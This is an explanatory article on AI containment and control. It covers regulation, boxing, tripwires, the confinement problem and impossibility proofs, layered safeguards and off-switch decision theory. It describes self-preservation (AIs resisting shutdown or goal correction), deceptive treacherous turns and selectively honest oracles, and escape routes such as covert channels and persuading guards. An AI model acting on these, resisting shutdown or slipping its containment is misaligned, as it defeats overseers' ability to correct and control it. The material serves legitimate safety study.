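# Total control as a strategy for AI: regulation, restricted deployment, confinement and shutdown

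## What total control means and why people propose it

Total control is a strategy for keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe by limiting what it can reach and do, whatever its goals. It has five parts: regulation, permissions, disclosure, confinement and shutdown. Together, these are meant to keep AI under human control even if its developers have misjudged it. Few advocates use the term "total control". They speak of containment, restraint or "tool AI", and most care more about some of the five parts than others.

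Researchers in AI safety distinguish capability control, which makes an AI safe by limiting what it can do, from alignment, which makes its goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Similarly, a hospital limits what its nurses can do by locking up its opiates, and also tries to hire honest nurses. Total control extends capability control beyond the single machine to the companies that build it and the governments that watch them.

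### The five parts

Regulation determines who may build powerful AI systems and on what terms. It usually applies to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Regulators usually measure these models by compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which is often counted in arithmetic operations. Disclosure rules require developers to report what their models can do and what has gone wrong. These rules can also cover internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model it has not released.

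A permission structure states which actions an AI may take alone, which need approval and who approves them. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running programs with little step-by-step human direction. Compartmentalised deployment divides AI's uses, users and powers into separate areas, so that no system or user has access to everything. Confinement, which researchers also call boxing, means running an AI in an isolated environment with few channels to the outside, all of them monitored. Engineers call a restricted environment for running or testing software a sandbox. Shutdown depends on a kill switch, which combines the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop a system with the authority to do so without a long wait for approval.

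A hypothetical case shows how these measures fit together. A company wants to train a frontier model for drug research. The law requires a licence for any training run that uses more than a certain amount of compute, and this run does. The regulator grants the licence on condition that the company trains the model in a sandbox with no internet connection, measures its abilities at set intervals, and pauses if any score nears a danger level set in the licence. Halfway through training, the model's score for attacking computer networks nears that level. The company pauses, reports the result, strengthens the sandbox and gets permission to continue.

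When training ends, the company has a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so the file stays in a guarded data centre. The company then makes a restricted release, in which forty vetted laboratories may use the model through a service that the company monitors and can withdraw. Each laboratory has its own compartment, closed to the others. The model may read papers and run simulations on its own, but a chemist must approve any order for materials, and nobody at the laboratory can let it alter its own software.

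In the fifth month, an agent built on the model reaches a computer outside its compartment. An alarm suspends the agent, and the engineer on duty suspends the service for all forty laboratories. The company tells the regulator the same day, and the regulator orders it to keep the model off until investigators find the cause.

The stop works because every copy runs on machines that the company controls. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the developer could not recall the copies, and only people willing to obey the order would stop running them. The regulator can act because it learned what happened through a disclosure rule. The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) warned that impatient managers might switch a system back on after a token change, gaining no safety even though the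 mechanism had worked perfectly.

### From Turing's power switch to Bostrom's taxonomy

Shutdown is the oldest of these ideas. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that even if we could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humans need ever make. Gizmodo points out that people who quote this line tend to omit its condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

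Bostrom's classification of control methods is the standard one. He was concerned with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. (Since September 2026 the White House has used "Super Intelligence" for all AI.) Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party appoints another to act for it and cannot be sure the other will act loyally. A sponsor has this problem with the engineers it pays, and background checks and audits help. The engineers have the same problem with the machine, and Bostrom argued that the familiar remedies are not enough there. He divided the new remedies into capability control and "motivation selection", which is roughly what people now call alignment. He listed four methods of capability control: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

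John Danaher, summarising Bostrom's book for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, describes a machine as having three components: an input channel, a processor, and a channel through which it acts. Boxing narrows the channels without changing the processor. Bostrom liked that physical boxes are easy to build, suit many kinds of AI, combine with other methods, and are unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. But a boxed system is less useful, and a perfectly isolated one is useless, because a person has to look at its output for it to do any good. A clever enough system might persuade that person. Bostrom also feared that the box would give its owners a false sense of security.

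Incentive methods reward the machine for cooperating. In Bostrom's most exact version, the AI values secret number sequences, called tokens, which its operators hand out at a steady rate and can destroy. The first token gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it can ever have, the next gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that rebellion carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperation less than 1%. If the satisfaction still to be won is 1, a machine that goes on cooperating expects more than 0.99, because it has a better than 99% chance of each token. A machine that rebels expects at most 0.98 × 0.99 from the next token, plus the remaining 0.01 if it seizes every later one, for a total of 0.9802, so it does better by cooperating. The arithmetic is correct, but the method depends on the operators being reliable, and Bostrom doubted that an AI would trust people to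 keep handing out tokens. The method also assumes that the operators can tell good service from bad.

Stunting limits the machine itself, for example by giving it slow hardware or little data. Too much stunting makes it just another dull program, but if there is too little, it may still find a way to become more capable. Withholding information is also less secure than it looks, because a strong reasoner could infer a good deal about the world from a database about peptide chemistry. Tripwires are automatic tests that monitor a system's behaviour, abilities or internal processes and shut it down at signs of danger. Bostrom thought them important during development but doubted that they could restrain a full superintelligence.

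He judged capability control as a whole to be "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", because unless people mean to confine a superintelligence forever, somebody must eventually give it acceptable goals. Capability control can still help with that task. A machine too simple to represent human values cannot be given them, and one that is already superintelligent may resist having its goals changed. Engineers therefore need time with a system that can represent human values but has little power to act, and capability control can keep it in that state. Each approach also provides a backup if the other fails. If confinement and goal training each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. Independence is the weak assumption, because a system with bad goals has a reason to look for ways out of its confinement.

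### The case for keeping human control

The argument for total control starts from the fact that nobody can yet verify that a capable model is aligned. CeSIA's *AGI Safety*, part of a textbook from a French research centre, says that researchers do not really know what a solution would have to look like. Testing gives limited evidence, because a model with harmful goals and enough foresight would behave well under observation to avoid being corrected or deleted. Good behaviour in tests is therefore consistent with a safe model or with a dangerous one that is waiting to act. Bostrom called the eventual change in behaviour a treacherous turn. With most technologies, engineers test in the laboratory, then in small trials, and extend use as confidence grows. Bostrom held that this procedure fails for a machine that can plan around it. Whether it fails for a given model depends largely on whether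 that model can do so, and the procedure probably still works for weak models.

Some errors also allow no second attempt. Bostrom observed that a failure ending in existential catastrophe can happen at most once. It could happen only after much success in developing AI, because only a very capable system could cause it. A long run of harmless accidents with weaker systems is therefore poor evidence about a system that strong.

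If alignment is uncertain and some mistakes are final, there is good reason to prefer an arrangement that keeps most mistakes repairable. If a confined model turns out to have bad goals, its engineers can stop it, study it and retrain it. They may never get that chance if they have trusted the model with open access to the world. Wrongly confining a safe model makes it less useful and delays its benefits, but people can release it later. This reasoning assumes that the engineers' stop command works. One way to secure that is corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting. But corrigibility depends on what the AI wants, so an advocate who relies on it is relying on alignment again. A pure control strategy has to ensure that engineers can stop the model even if it resists.

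The argument is stronger because the opportunity to establish control may not last. Bostrom insisted that people must install their method of control before a system becomes superintelligent, because the system may be able to refuse afterwards. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a similar point about governments, which may lose the means to restrain AI before they decide to use them. A government can keep the power to stop AI without using it, but may be unable to regain that power after giving it up.

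The forum essay *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?* argues that partial containment still gives people time, while partial alignment could be catastrophic. The reasoning is that imperfect containment slows a system down and gives its operators a chance to notice a problem, whereas an AI with almost the right goals may pursue the wrong ones with all its power. This argument has some merit, but it overstates the contrast. Containment can also fail all at once, since a single way out is enough, and an AI that has flawed values but reliably accepts correction might be much safer than a hostile one under decent containment.

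Critics reply that delay alone doesn't solve the problem. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* say that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, reports that their community of AI safety writers thinks a box is unlikely to hold such a system in the long term. Formal impossibility arguments later supported this view. The essay treats delay as the worst case and calls it valuable, since people could use the time to work on alignment.

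Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) gives the fullest defence of buying time. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that safety research takes time even if AI systems come to do most of it, so a society should at least build the ability to slow AI development. A developer that slows down alone, however, gains only as much time as its lead allows. Carlsmith responds with a hypothetical race between two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of human extinction is 50%; if your rival does, it is 60%; if neither rushes, it is 10%. You do better to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and you may well prefer to wait too. Both racing and waiting can therefore be stable, and the outcome depends partly on what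 each country expects the other to do. Carlsmith concedes that a government that does not believe in the danger would rush anyway.

### Three versions of the strategy

Advocates disagree about how long control should last. The forum essay proposes confining AI until researchers have solved alignment, then relaxing the controls. Bostrom proposes a similar temporary measure. Carlsmith takes a similar view, though he would slow AI development as well as guard the systems it produces, and he rejects the idea that safety researchers should give up technical work to campaign for restraint. Aaron Scher, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues for a treaty that would halt development short of superintelligence, partly because learning to align such systems may take a long time.

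Others would use contained systems permanently. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, comes closest to this position. His book *The Coming Wave* (2023), summarised in the P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. His ten steps toward it include audits, choke points to slow development, regulation and treaties, and he sets no date after which society could give up this control. He acknowledges that past attempts to contain technology, including resistance to the printing press and Tokugawa Japan's resistance to foreign inventions, all failed in the long run.

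Bostrom did not advocate permanent containment, but he described a machine suited to it, an oracle that only answers questions. Even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. When checking takes more work, people could verify a random sample of answers. But a deceptive oracle might answer truthfully only when it expected that someone could check.

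The remaining version limits capability itself. Its clearest advocate is the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and to encourage "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. His proposals include legal caps on compute, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and guarantees that those systems are safe and controllable before anyone develops or deploys them. Aguirre's limit is not strictly permanent either, because he would let humanity choose to raise it once science and government were ready. Some proposed bans on superintelligence are conditional in the same way.

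Each version can fail in a different way. Temporary control, meant as a bridge, is useless if nobody develops what is supposed to follow it. Permanent containment has to work every year, and even a 1% annual chance of a serious escape adds up to about 5% over five years and about 40% over fifty. A ceiling on AI capability avoids the need to confine a superintelligence, but it has to be enforced wherever someone could build one.

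### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A formal argument, such as Bostrom's calculation about reward tokens, can apply to machines that nobody has built. Its conclusion holds if its assumptions do, but the argument can't establish how closely a real system fits them. A proof that no confinement is perfect would also leave open whether good confinement could hold a particular model for the two years its operators need.

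Experiments are better for studying details, because a researcher can change one safeguard at a time and count how often the guards or the software fail. But participants know that little is at stake, and researchers can only test today's models. Good results are least informative about Bostrom's main worry, which is that a model might behave well because it is being tested.

Incident reports come from real use, and a single one can refute a claim that a barrier is secure. The 2026 reports of AI agents leaving their test environments are evidence of this kind. Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the runs in which nothing happened. The reports may be incomplete, because developers often decide what to publish and breaches can go unnoticed.

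The history of releases, laws and enforcement is the best guide to whether companies keep to their own restrictions, whether regulators use their powers, and what is lost through delay. A record without serious harm is hard to interpret, because a rule may have prevented harm or may never have been seriously tested. No such record covers a system more intelligent than the people controlling it. Bostrom warned that greater intelligence might make machines safer for years and then, past some point, more dangerous, in which case the trend would look reassuring until it failed.

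## Formal arguments on whether a capable AI can be confined

Computer scientists were studying confinement decades before dangerous AI existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, for instance to calculate a tax return. The program may do the job badly, which leaves the customer with wrong results as evidence, or it may pass the data to its owner, which usually leaves no trace. Lampson asked how the customer could run such a program so that it could not leak the data, even if its author had written it to do so, and called this the confinement problem.

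Lampson sorted leaks into three types of channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program leaves data for an outsider to read later. Legitimate channels are the program's intended outputs, such as the bill for its services, whose figures could encode a message. Covert channels are side effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load the program puts on a shared computer. A strict format for bills cuts that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice, but eliminating it is much harder. Covert channels may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a message can get through any side effect that is not exactly zero.

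Complete isolation would stop all these leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His alternative relies on a trusted supervisor program. Any untrusted program that the confined one calls must also be confined, and the supervisor allows only what the customer has specified into any legitimate or covert channel. For example, the customer calculates the bill in advance from published prices, and the owner can only accept or refuse the job. If enforcement is too burdensome, the customer can settle for a cap on the rate of leakage. Lampson argued that such a supervisor is possible, but he doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Security therefore depends on how complete the list of known channels is.

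### Why an answer is also a means of influence

Lampson's remedy works for a bill because the customer can calculate what the bill should be, but it can't work for an AI's answer. People consult an AI because they don't know the answer, and they would learn nothing if they dictated its output. An answer is also useful only if it can change what the reader does next, so a system that chooses the answer has some control over events outside its box. A confined AI with bad goals might therefore need only the person who asked the question, rather than the outside accomplice that Lampson's program needed.

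The length of the output limits this influence. One yes-or-no answer can steer the reader between two courses of action, and twenty such answers can select one of about a million (2 to the power of 20). Shorter answers therefore make an AI safer, but any output leaves it some influence.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied oracles, AIs that only answer questions, which Bostrom also discussed in *Superintelligence*. It concluded that even these would be considerably challenging to control. The harm a dishonest oracle could do depends largely on what people ask it. If they ask for a mathematical proof, it can do little except choose among valid proofs. If they ask which economic policy a government should adopt, they may not find out whether the advice was honest until years after acting on it. The questions for which people would most want a superintelligent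 adviser tend to be of this second kind.

### Rules for building a container

Later researchers turned Lampson's problem into specifications. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) sought a container for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability at most mental tasks, before engineers understood its abilities and motives. Engineers need tests to find out how dangerous such a system is, but running those tests may itself be dangerous. In the paper's example, an AI trained only to score highly in a video game might discover that it can score far higher by exploiting flaws in the game, and then in the computer running it, than by playing. It would then escape its container even though nobody had given it a hostile goal.

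Babcock and his co-authors set six requirements for a container. It should close unintended channels in and out, and protect logs from tampering. It should run checks that can shut the AI down, and the AI should be unable to remove those checks or study them in detail. Engineers should be able to repeat a test exactly and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and experiments running side by side should be unable to communicate. Much of this goes beyond Lampson's concern with leaks, because Babcock and his co-authors also wanted engineers to be able to trust what they saw. They therefore thought it insufficient to "air-gap" a computer, or physically disconnect it from any network, since an AI on a disconnected machine might still falsify its test results or alter the hardware for later use.

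*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, the second paper by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), sorts containers by strength and cost. Light containment uses cheap, familiar tools such as firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines, which run one operating system inside another. Medium containment adds measures with modest costs, such as erasing between runs what the AI has learned about its researchers, or having independent supervisors watch it live and practise with drills. Heavy containment is for a superintelligence, and engineers need strong theoretical reasons to believe it can't be circumvented. Examples are allowing the AI only a few yes-or-no answers, in shuffled order, or running it entirely on encrypted data.

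Babcock and colleagues expected that a developer using heavy containment would fall behind its competitors, and that responsible teams might accept the medium level. This is a problem for total control, because competition would rule out the only level designed for the most dangerous systems. Like Bostrom, they saw containment as a temporary aid to alignment. Even this purpose conflicts with security, because an AI that knows little about people is less able to manipulate them but would also struggle to learn what they value.

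The main design rule in both papers is to assume that every component has a flaw. Babcock and colleagues looked up the major sandboxes and virtual machines and found that researchers had discovered critical vulnerabilities in every one within the previous two years. They therefore proposed stacking mechanisms that work in different ways, so that one flaw would not defeat them all. They also proposed alarms, so that operators could stop an AI that had broken only the innermost layer, but warned that developers might switch off an alarm that gave too many false positives.

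### A proof that no test catches every harmful program

All these rules reduce risk without removing it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that a perfect guarantee of containment is impossible in principle. They imagined a control procedure that inspects a program *R* and its input *D*, stops the program if running it would harm humans, and otherwise lets it run. The procedure needs a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and returns the right answer. Their theorem is that no such test exists for all programs and inputs.

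The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no method can answer this for every program. If such a method existed, somebody could write a program that runs the method on its own code, then stops if the method predicts it will run forever and runs forever if the method predicts it will stop. The method would be wrong about that program, so no method can be right about all programs.

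Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. For any program *T* and input *I*, they construct a program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something that certainly harms humans. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if *T* stops, so it is harmful exactly when *T* stops on *I*. Applying a perfect test for harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since this would work for every *T* and *I*, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect test for harm can exist.

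For example, suppose *T* searches through the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that no such number exists. Whether HaltHarm is dangerous then depends on whether the conjecture is true, so a perfect test for harm would have to settle the conjecture and every other question that could be built into a program this way.

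To extend the proof from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, and that its instructions include at least one harmful action. Checking such a machine would then be as hard as checking every program, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

### What the proof leaves possible

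The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a single test that works on every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that engineers need to know about particular programs. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops, for example, is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem.

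Alfonseca and colleagues define control as a strategy that stops harmful programs and allows all others, but a cautious operator can give up the second requirement. For example, a laboratory could run a program only if someone produces a proof of its safety that passes a mechanical check within a week. This procedure always finishes, and if the proofs are sound it never admits a harmful program, but it rejects harmless programs whose safety nobody managed to prove. The theorem shows that no rule can avoid both kinds of mistake for every program, but the operator can still choose the safer mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for approximate methods, with an error rate that is very small but never zero.

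They anticipated the objection that people can verify particular programs. They replied that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has a stated property, works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use general-purpose languages and take the state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak, because people also write ordinary programs in general-purpose languages and prove things about them. CSER added that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but that does not make people unpredictable in principle. The point about the input is stronger, because a proof can cover only what somebody has described, and an AI that responds to everything happening in the world will meet situations that its designers never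 described.

Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem of 1953, which they take to mean that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of programs. The theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it is written. A method can check whether a program is longer than a thousand lines, or whether its text contains a command to open a network connection, without solving the halting problem. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) builds a separate mathematical framework for traits of machines, such as being contained or being moral, and finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a method could decide them. This result removes one proof of impossibility but does not provide a test for containment.

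The busy beaver problem shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no single method can identify it for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues used the problem to indicate how hard containment would be, because in 2021 nobody had identified the busy beaver even for machines with five internal states. In 2024 an online group of researchers and amateurs settled that case with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem remains unsolvable. Alfonseca and colleagues had already noted that an undecidable problem can be answered for any fixed size, though the method needed grows more complex without limit.

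It is still hard to prove that an advanced AI is harmless, mainly because nobody can write "does not harm humans" as an exact mathematical property or calculate all the consequences of a piece of advice. That would be true even if the halting problem had a solution. The software around the AI is a more promising subject for proof, because engineers wrote it themselves, it is much smaller than the AI, and they can exactly state properties such as "no data leaves except through this connection."

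### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, proofs about real software were too expensive for most uses. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem, describes a way to give most of this work to Claude, Anthropic's large language model (LLM). Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are reusable software that other programs depend on. The libraries came from a Google project that tests widely used code, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

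The libraries already had "fuzzing" tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, but can only sample the possible inputs. The team converted these tests into exact mathematical statements, and Claude then proved that the test programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, according to the Russian-language OpenNET news item *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

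No person could read that many lines, but nobody needs to because Claude wrote the proofs to be checked by Rocq, a program that checks each step mechanically and rejects a false proof no matter who wrote it. Developers could therefore use an AI they don't fully trust to strengthen the container for the next AI.

The project is good evidence that verified components are becoming practical to build, but weaker evidence that a verified container is near. Most of the proofs show only that a library won't crash from memory errors, not that it does its job correctly, though the team did prove that one compression program matched its published standard. The test programs were also single-threaded, meaning they did one thing at a time, whereas containers for frontier models have to manage many processors at once. Babcock and colleagues singled out the software that controls graphics processors, which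 AI depends on, as a serious difficulty because it is complicated and needs direct access to the hardware.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof applies only to its own model of the software and its own specification, the statement of what the software should do. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but observes that formally verified systems can still have bugs. If a specification limits which files an AI may write but omits Lampson's covert channels, the software can satisfy it and still leak information.

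Most such proofs assume that the processor and memory behave as their manuals describe, but hardware sometimes doesn't. Babcock and colleagues cited a case in which code inside a web browser corrupted a computer's memory by triggering a hardware fault. A proof that a firewall enforces its rules also doesn't help if an engineer wrote the wrong rules. People can also undermine confinement. Developers sometimes create a forbidden connection to get around a technical problem, an employee might release an AI out of conviction, and a persuasive AI might talk a guard into helping it.

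### Layers, and the number of uses

Because no single barrier covers all this, most designs use several. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, gathered more than 50 proposed safeguards and arranged them like the protections of a nuclear power plant. A plant has a reactor designed so that a runaway chain reaction can't easily start, detectors that trigger neutron-absorbing emergency rods if one does, a concrete building around the reactor, and an exclusion zone around the building. Turchin's equivalents are an AI that is safe by design, monitors that halt it at the first sign of betrayal or unauthorised self-improvement, isolation from the outside world, and emergency measures against an AI that has already escaped.

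The comparison with a nuclear plant emphasises the inner layers. Plant operators keep the reaction at a steady, useful level rather than relying on the building to contain an explosion. Turchin likewise wants to keep an AI below the capability level at which it could defeat its container, and he gives isolation alone about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. He guesses intuitively that the safe level is about the ability of ten people working together, and he thinks a system equal to more than a thousand people would break most defences. The comparison is weaker for the outermost layer because radioactive contamination thins out with distance and time, as he notes, while an escaped AI could gain resources.

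Turchin's most practical suggestion is to limit how often anyone uses a powerful AI. However good the container, risk builds up over repeated uses, as it does over years. If each use independently has a chance *p* of disastrous failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%. Turchin's own example has a failure rate ten times lower, which leaves a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 questions safely. He thinks that might be enough for a few very hard problems such as ageing.

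| Chance of failure per use | 100 uses | 1,000 uses | 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Nobody knows *p* for a real container. The AI agents that left their test environments in 2026 show only that it is above zero. The formula also assumes that each use carries the same independent risk, so it may overstate or understate the total. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the container has a fatal flaw, and the AI would exploit it on the first day, a thousand uses are hardly more dangerous than one. If instead the AI learns something about its container each time, *p* rises and the table understates the risk.

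Counting uses can also mislead. To reduce the number of uses, Turchin suggests asking an oracle once for the code of a simpler AI that could then search for life-extending drugs. But a single long program gives the oracle far more room for influence than a thousand yes-or-no answers would. Unless people can verify the code, limiting the amount of output may matter more than limiting the number of questions.

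Adding layers reduces *p*, and does so very quickly if the layers fail independently. In Turchin's example, four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000. Thirty poor safeguards that each fail nine times in ten would all fail together only about 4% of the time.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates understates the risk if one cause can defeat several layers. Suppose that one time in a hundred something disables all four at once, such as a stolen administrator's password or a flaw in software that they share. Each layer still fails one time in ten, but all four fail together slightly more than one time in a hundred, about a hundred times as often as if they failed independently. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, but removing that weakness would help a great deal. This is why Babcock and colleagues recommend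 combining mechanisms of different types.

A capable AI that wanted to escape would make the layers even less independent, because the skill that got it through one would help with the next. Turchin acknowledges a version of this objection, which he attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a powerful enough agent might pass every stage or find a way around them all. The calculations are therefore more believable for AI of roughly human ability, and Turchin limits his claims to such systems. Alarms also help with these systems, because an AI that needs time to get through each layer can be caught between layers.

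Even a very good container is likely to fail eventually under mass use. A service that answers a million questions a day and fails disastrously once in every hundred million uses, on average, has a 97% chance of at least one such failure within a year. Turchin accepts that any containment system will eventually break if millions of AIs run for many years, and he would reserve the most powerful AIs for problems that nothing simpler can solve.

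## Formal arguments on whether an AI would accept being switched off

When confinement fails, operators can still switch the AI off, unless it has interfered with the switch. Whether a capable AI would interfere depends on its goals. Researchers study this question with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between options whose results are uncertain. They often write that an AI "wants" something or "prefers" it to an alternative, but they mean only that the AI reliably chooses it when it could have either.

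### Why most goals give an AI a reason to stay on

The standard argument goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who pointed out in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent for coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. If it can work this out and is able to disable its switch, its task gives it a reason to disable it, even if it has no fear of death or built-in drive to survive. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to changes of goal. An AI that judges the future by its present goal will give a low rating to any future in which it pursues a different one, so it has a reason to resist correction too.

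The argument assumes that the AI chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, knows that people can switch it off, and has some means of stopping them. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent it. The argument also assumes that more running time would help the AI achieve its goal, and that the AI would gain more by resisting than it loses.

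An AI may also have several goals. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that if one goal gives an AI a reason to survive, that doesn't determine what it will do overall. For example, a robot that values both coffee and its owner's wishes might let the owner switch it off. Showing that an AI would cause an existential catastrophe takes stronger assumptions than showing that it would resist shutdown, because such a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, including any that involve human welfare.

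Mathematicians have tried to quantify the claim that an AI with almost any goal would avoid being switched off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. The rooms lead to further options and shutdown leads to none, so the agent tends to avoid shutdown. As a simplified example, if an agent could end up in any of ten states, including shutdown, and each was equally likely to be the best for its goal, shutdown would be best for only one goal in ten. But engineers don't pick goals at random, and an agent could avoid shutdown without doing anything catastrophic.

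Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to take training into account by assuming that an AI is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. Then for every set that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two of the rewards gives an equally likely set that favours staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one before. This is a good objection to the assumption, but it doesn't show that models generalise well about shutdown in particular.

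Current models usually stop when told to, but none of the seven tested in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) did so every time. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting, and one model's failure rate reached 11.7%. Thorstad considers earlier tests weak evidence about catastrophe because the most thorough of them involved no significant harm.

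### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an AI would choose to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what *U* is. It can act without letting the human intervene, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

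Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values of *U* weighted by their probabilities. A rational human who knows *U* will allow the action if *U* is positive and switch the robot off if *U* is negative. Deferring to the human is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off, because the human blocks the action only when *U* is negative.

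Suppose the robot believes that *U* is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot does better by keeping its off switch working.

The result changes if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a lone toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

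The robot also has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain about *U*. If it is sure that *U* is +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 − 10*e*. Deferring to a perfect human then gains nothing, and deferring to anyone else is worse than acting. The table keeps the same two possible values of *U* and changes only the robot's confidence.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
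|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An overconfident robot would therefore override quite reliable people. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result, that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick out useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also acknowledged that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with another source might disable the switch, use that source, and then decide for itself.

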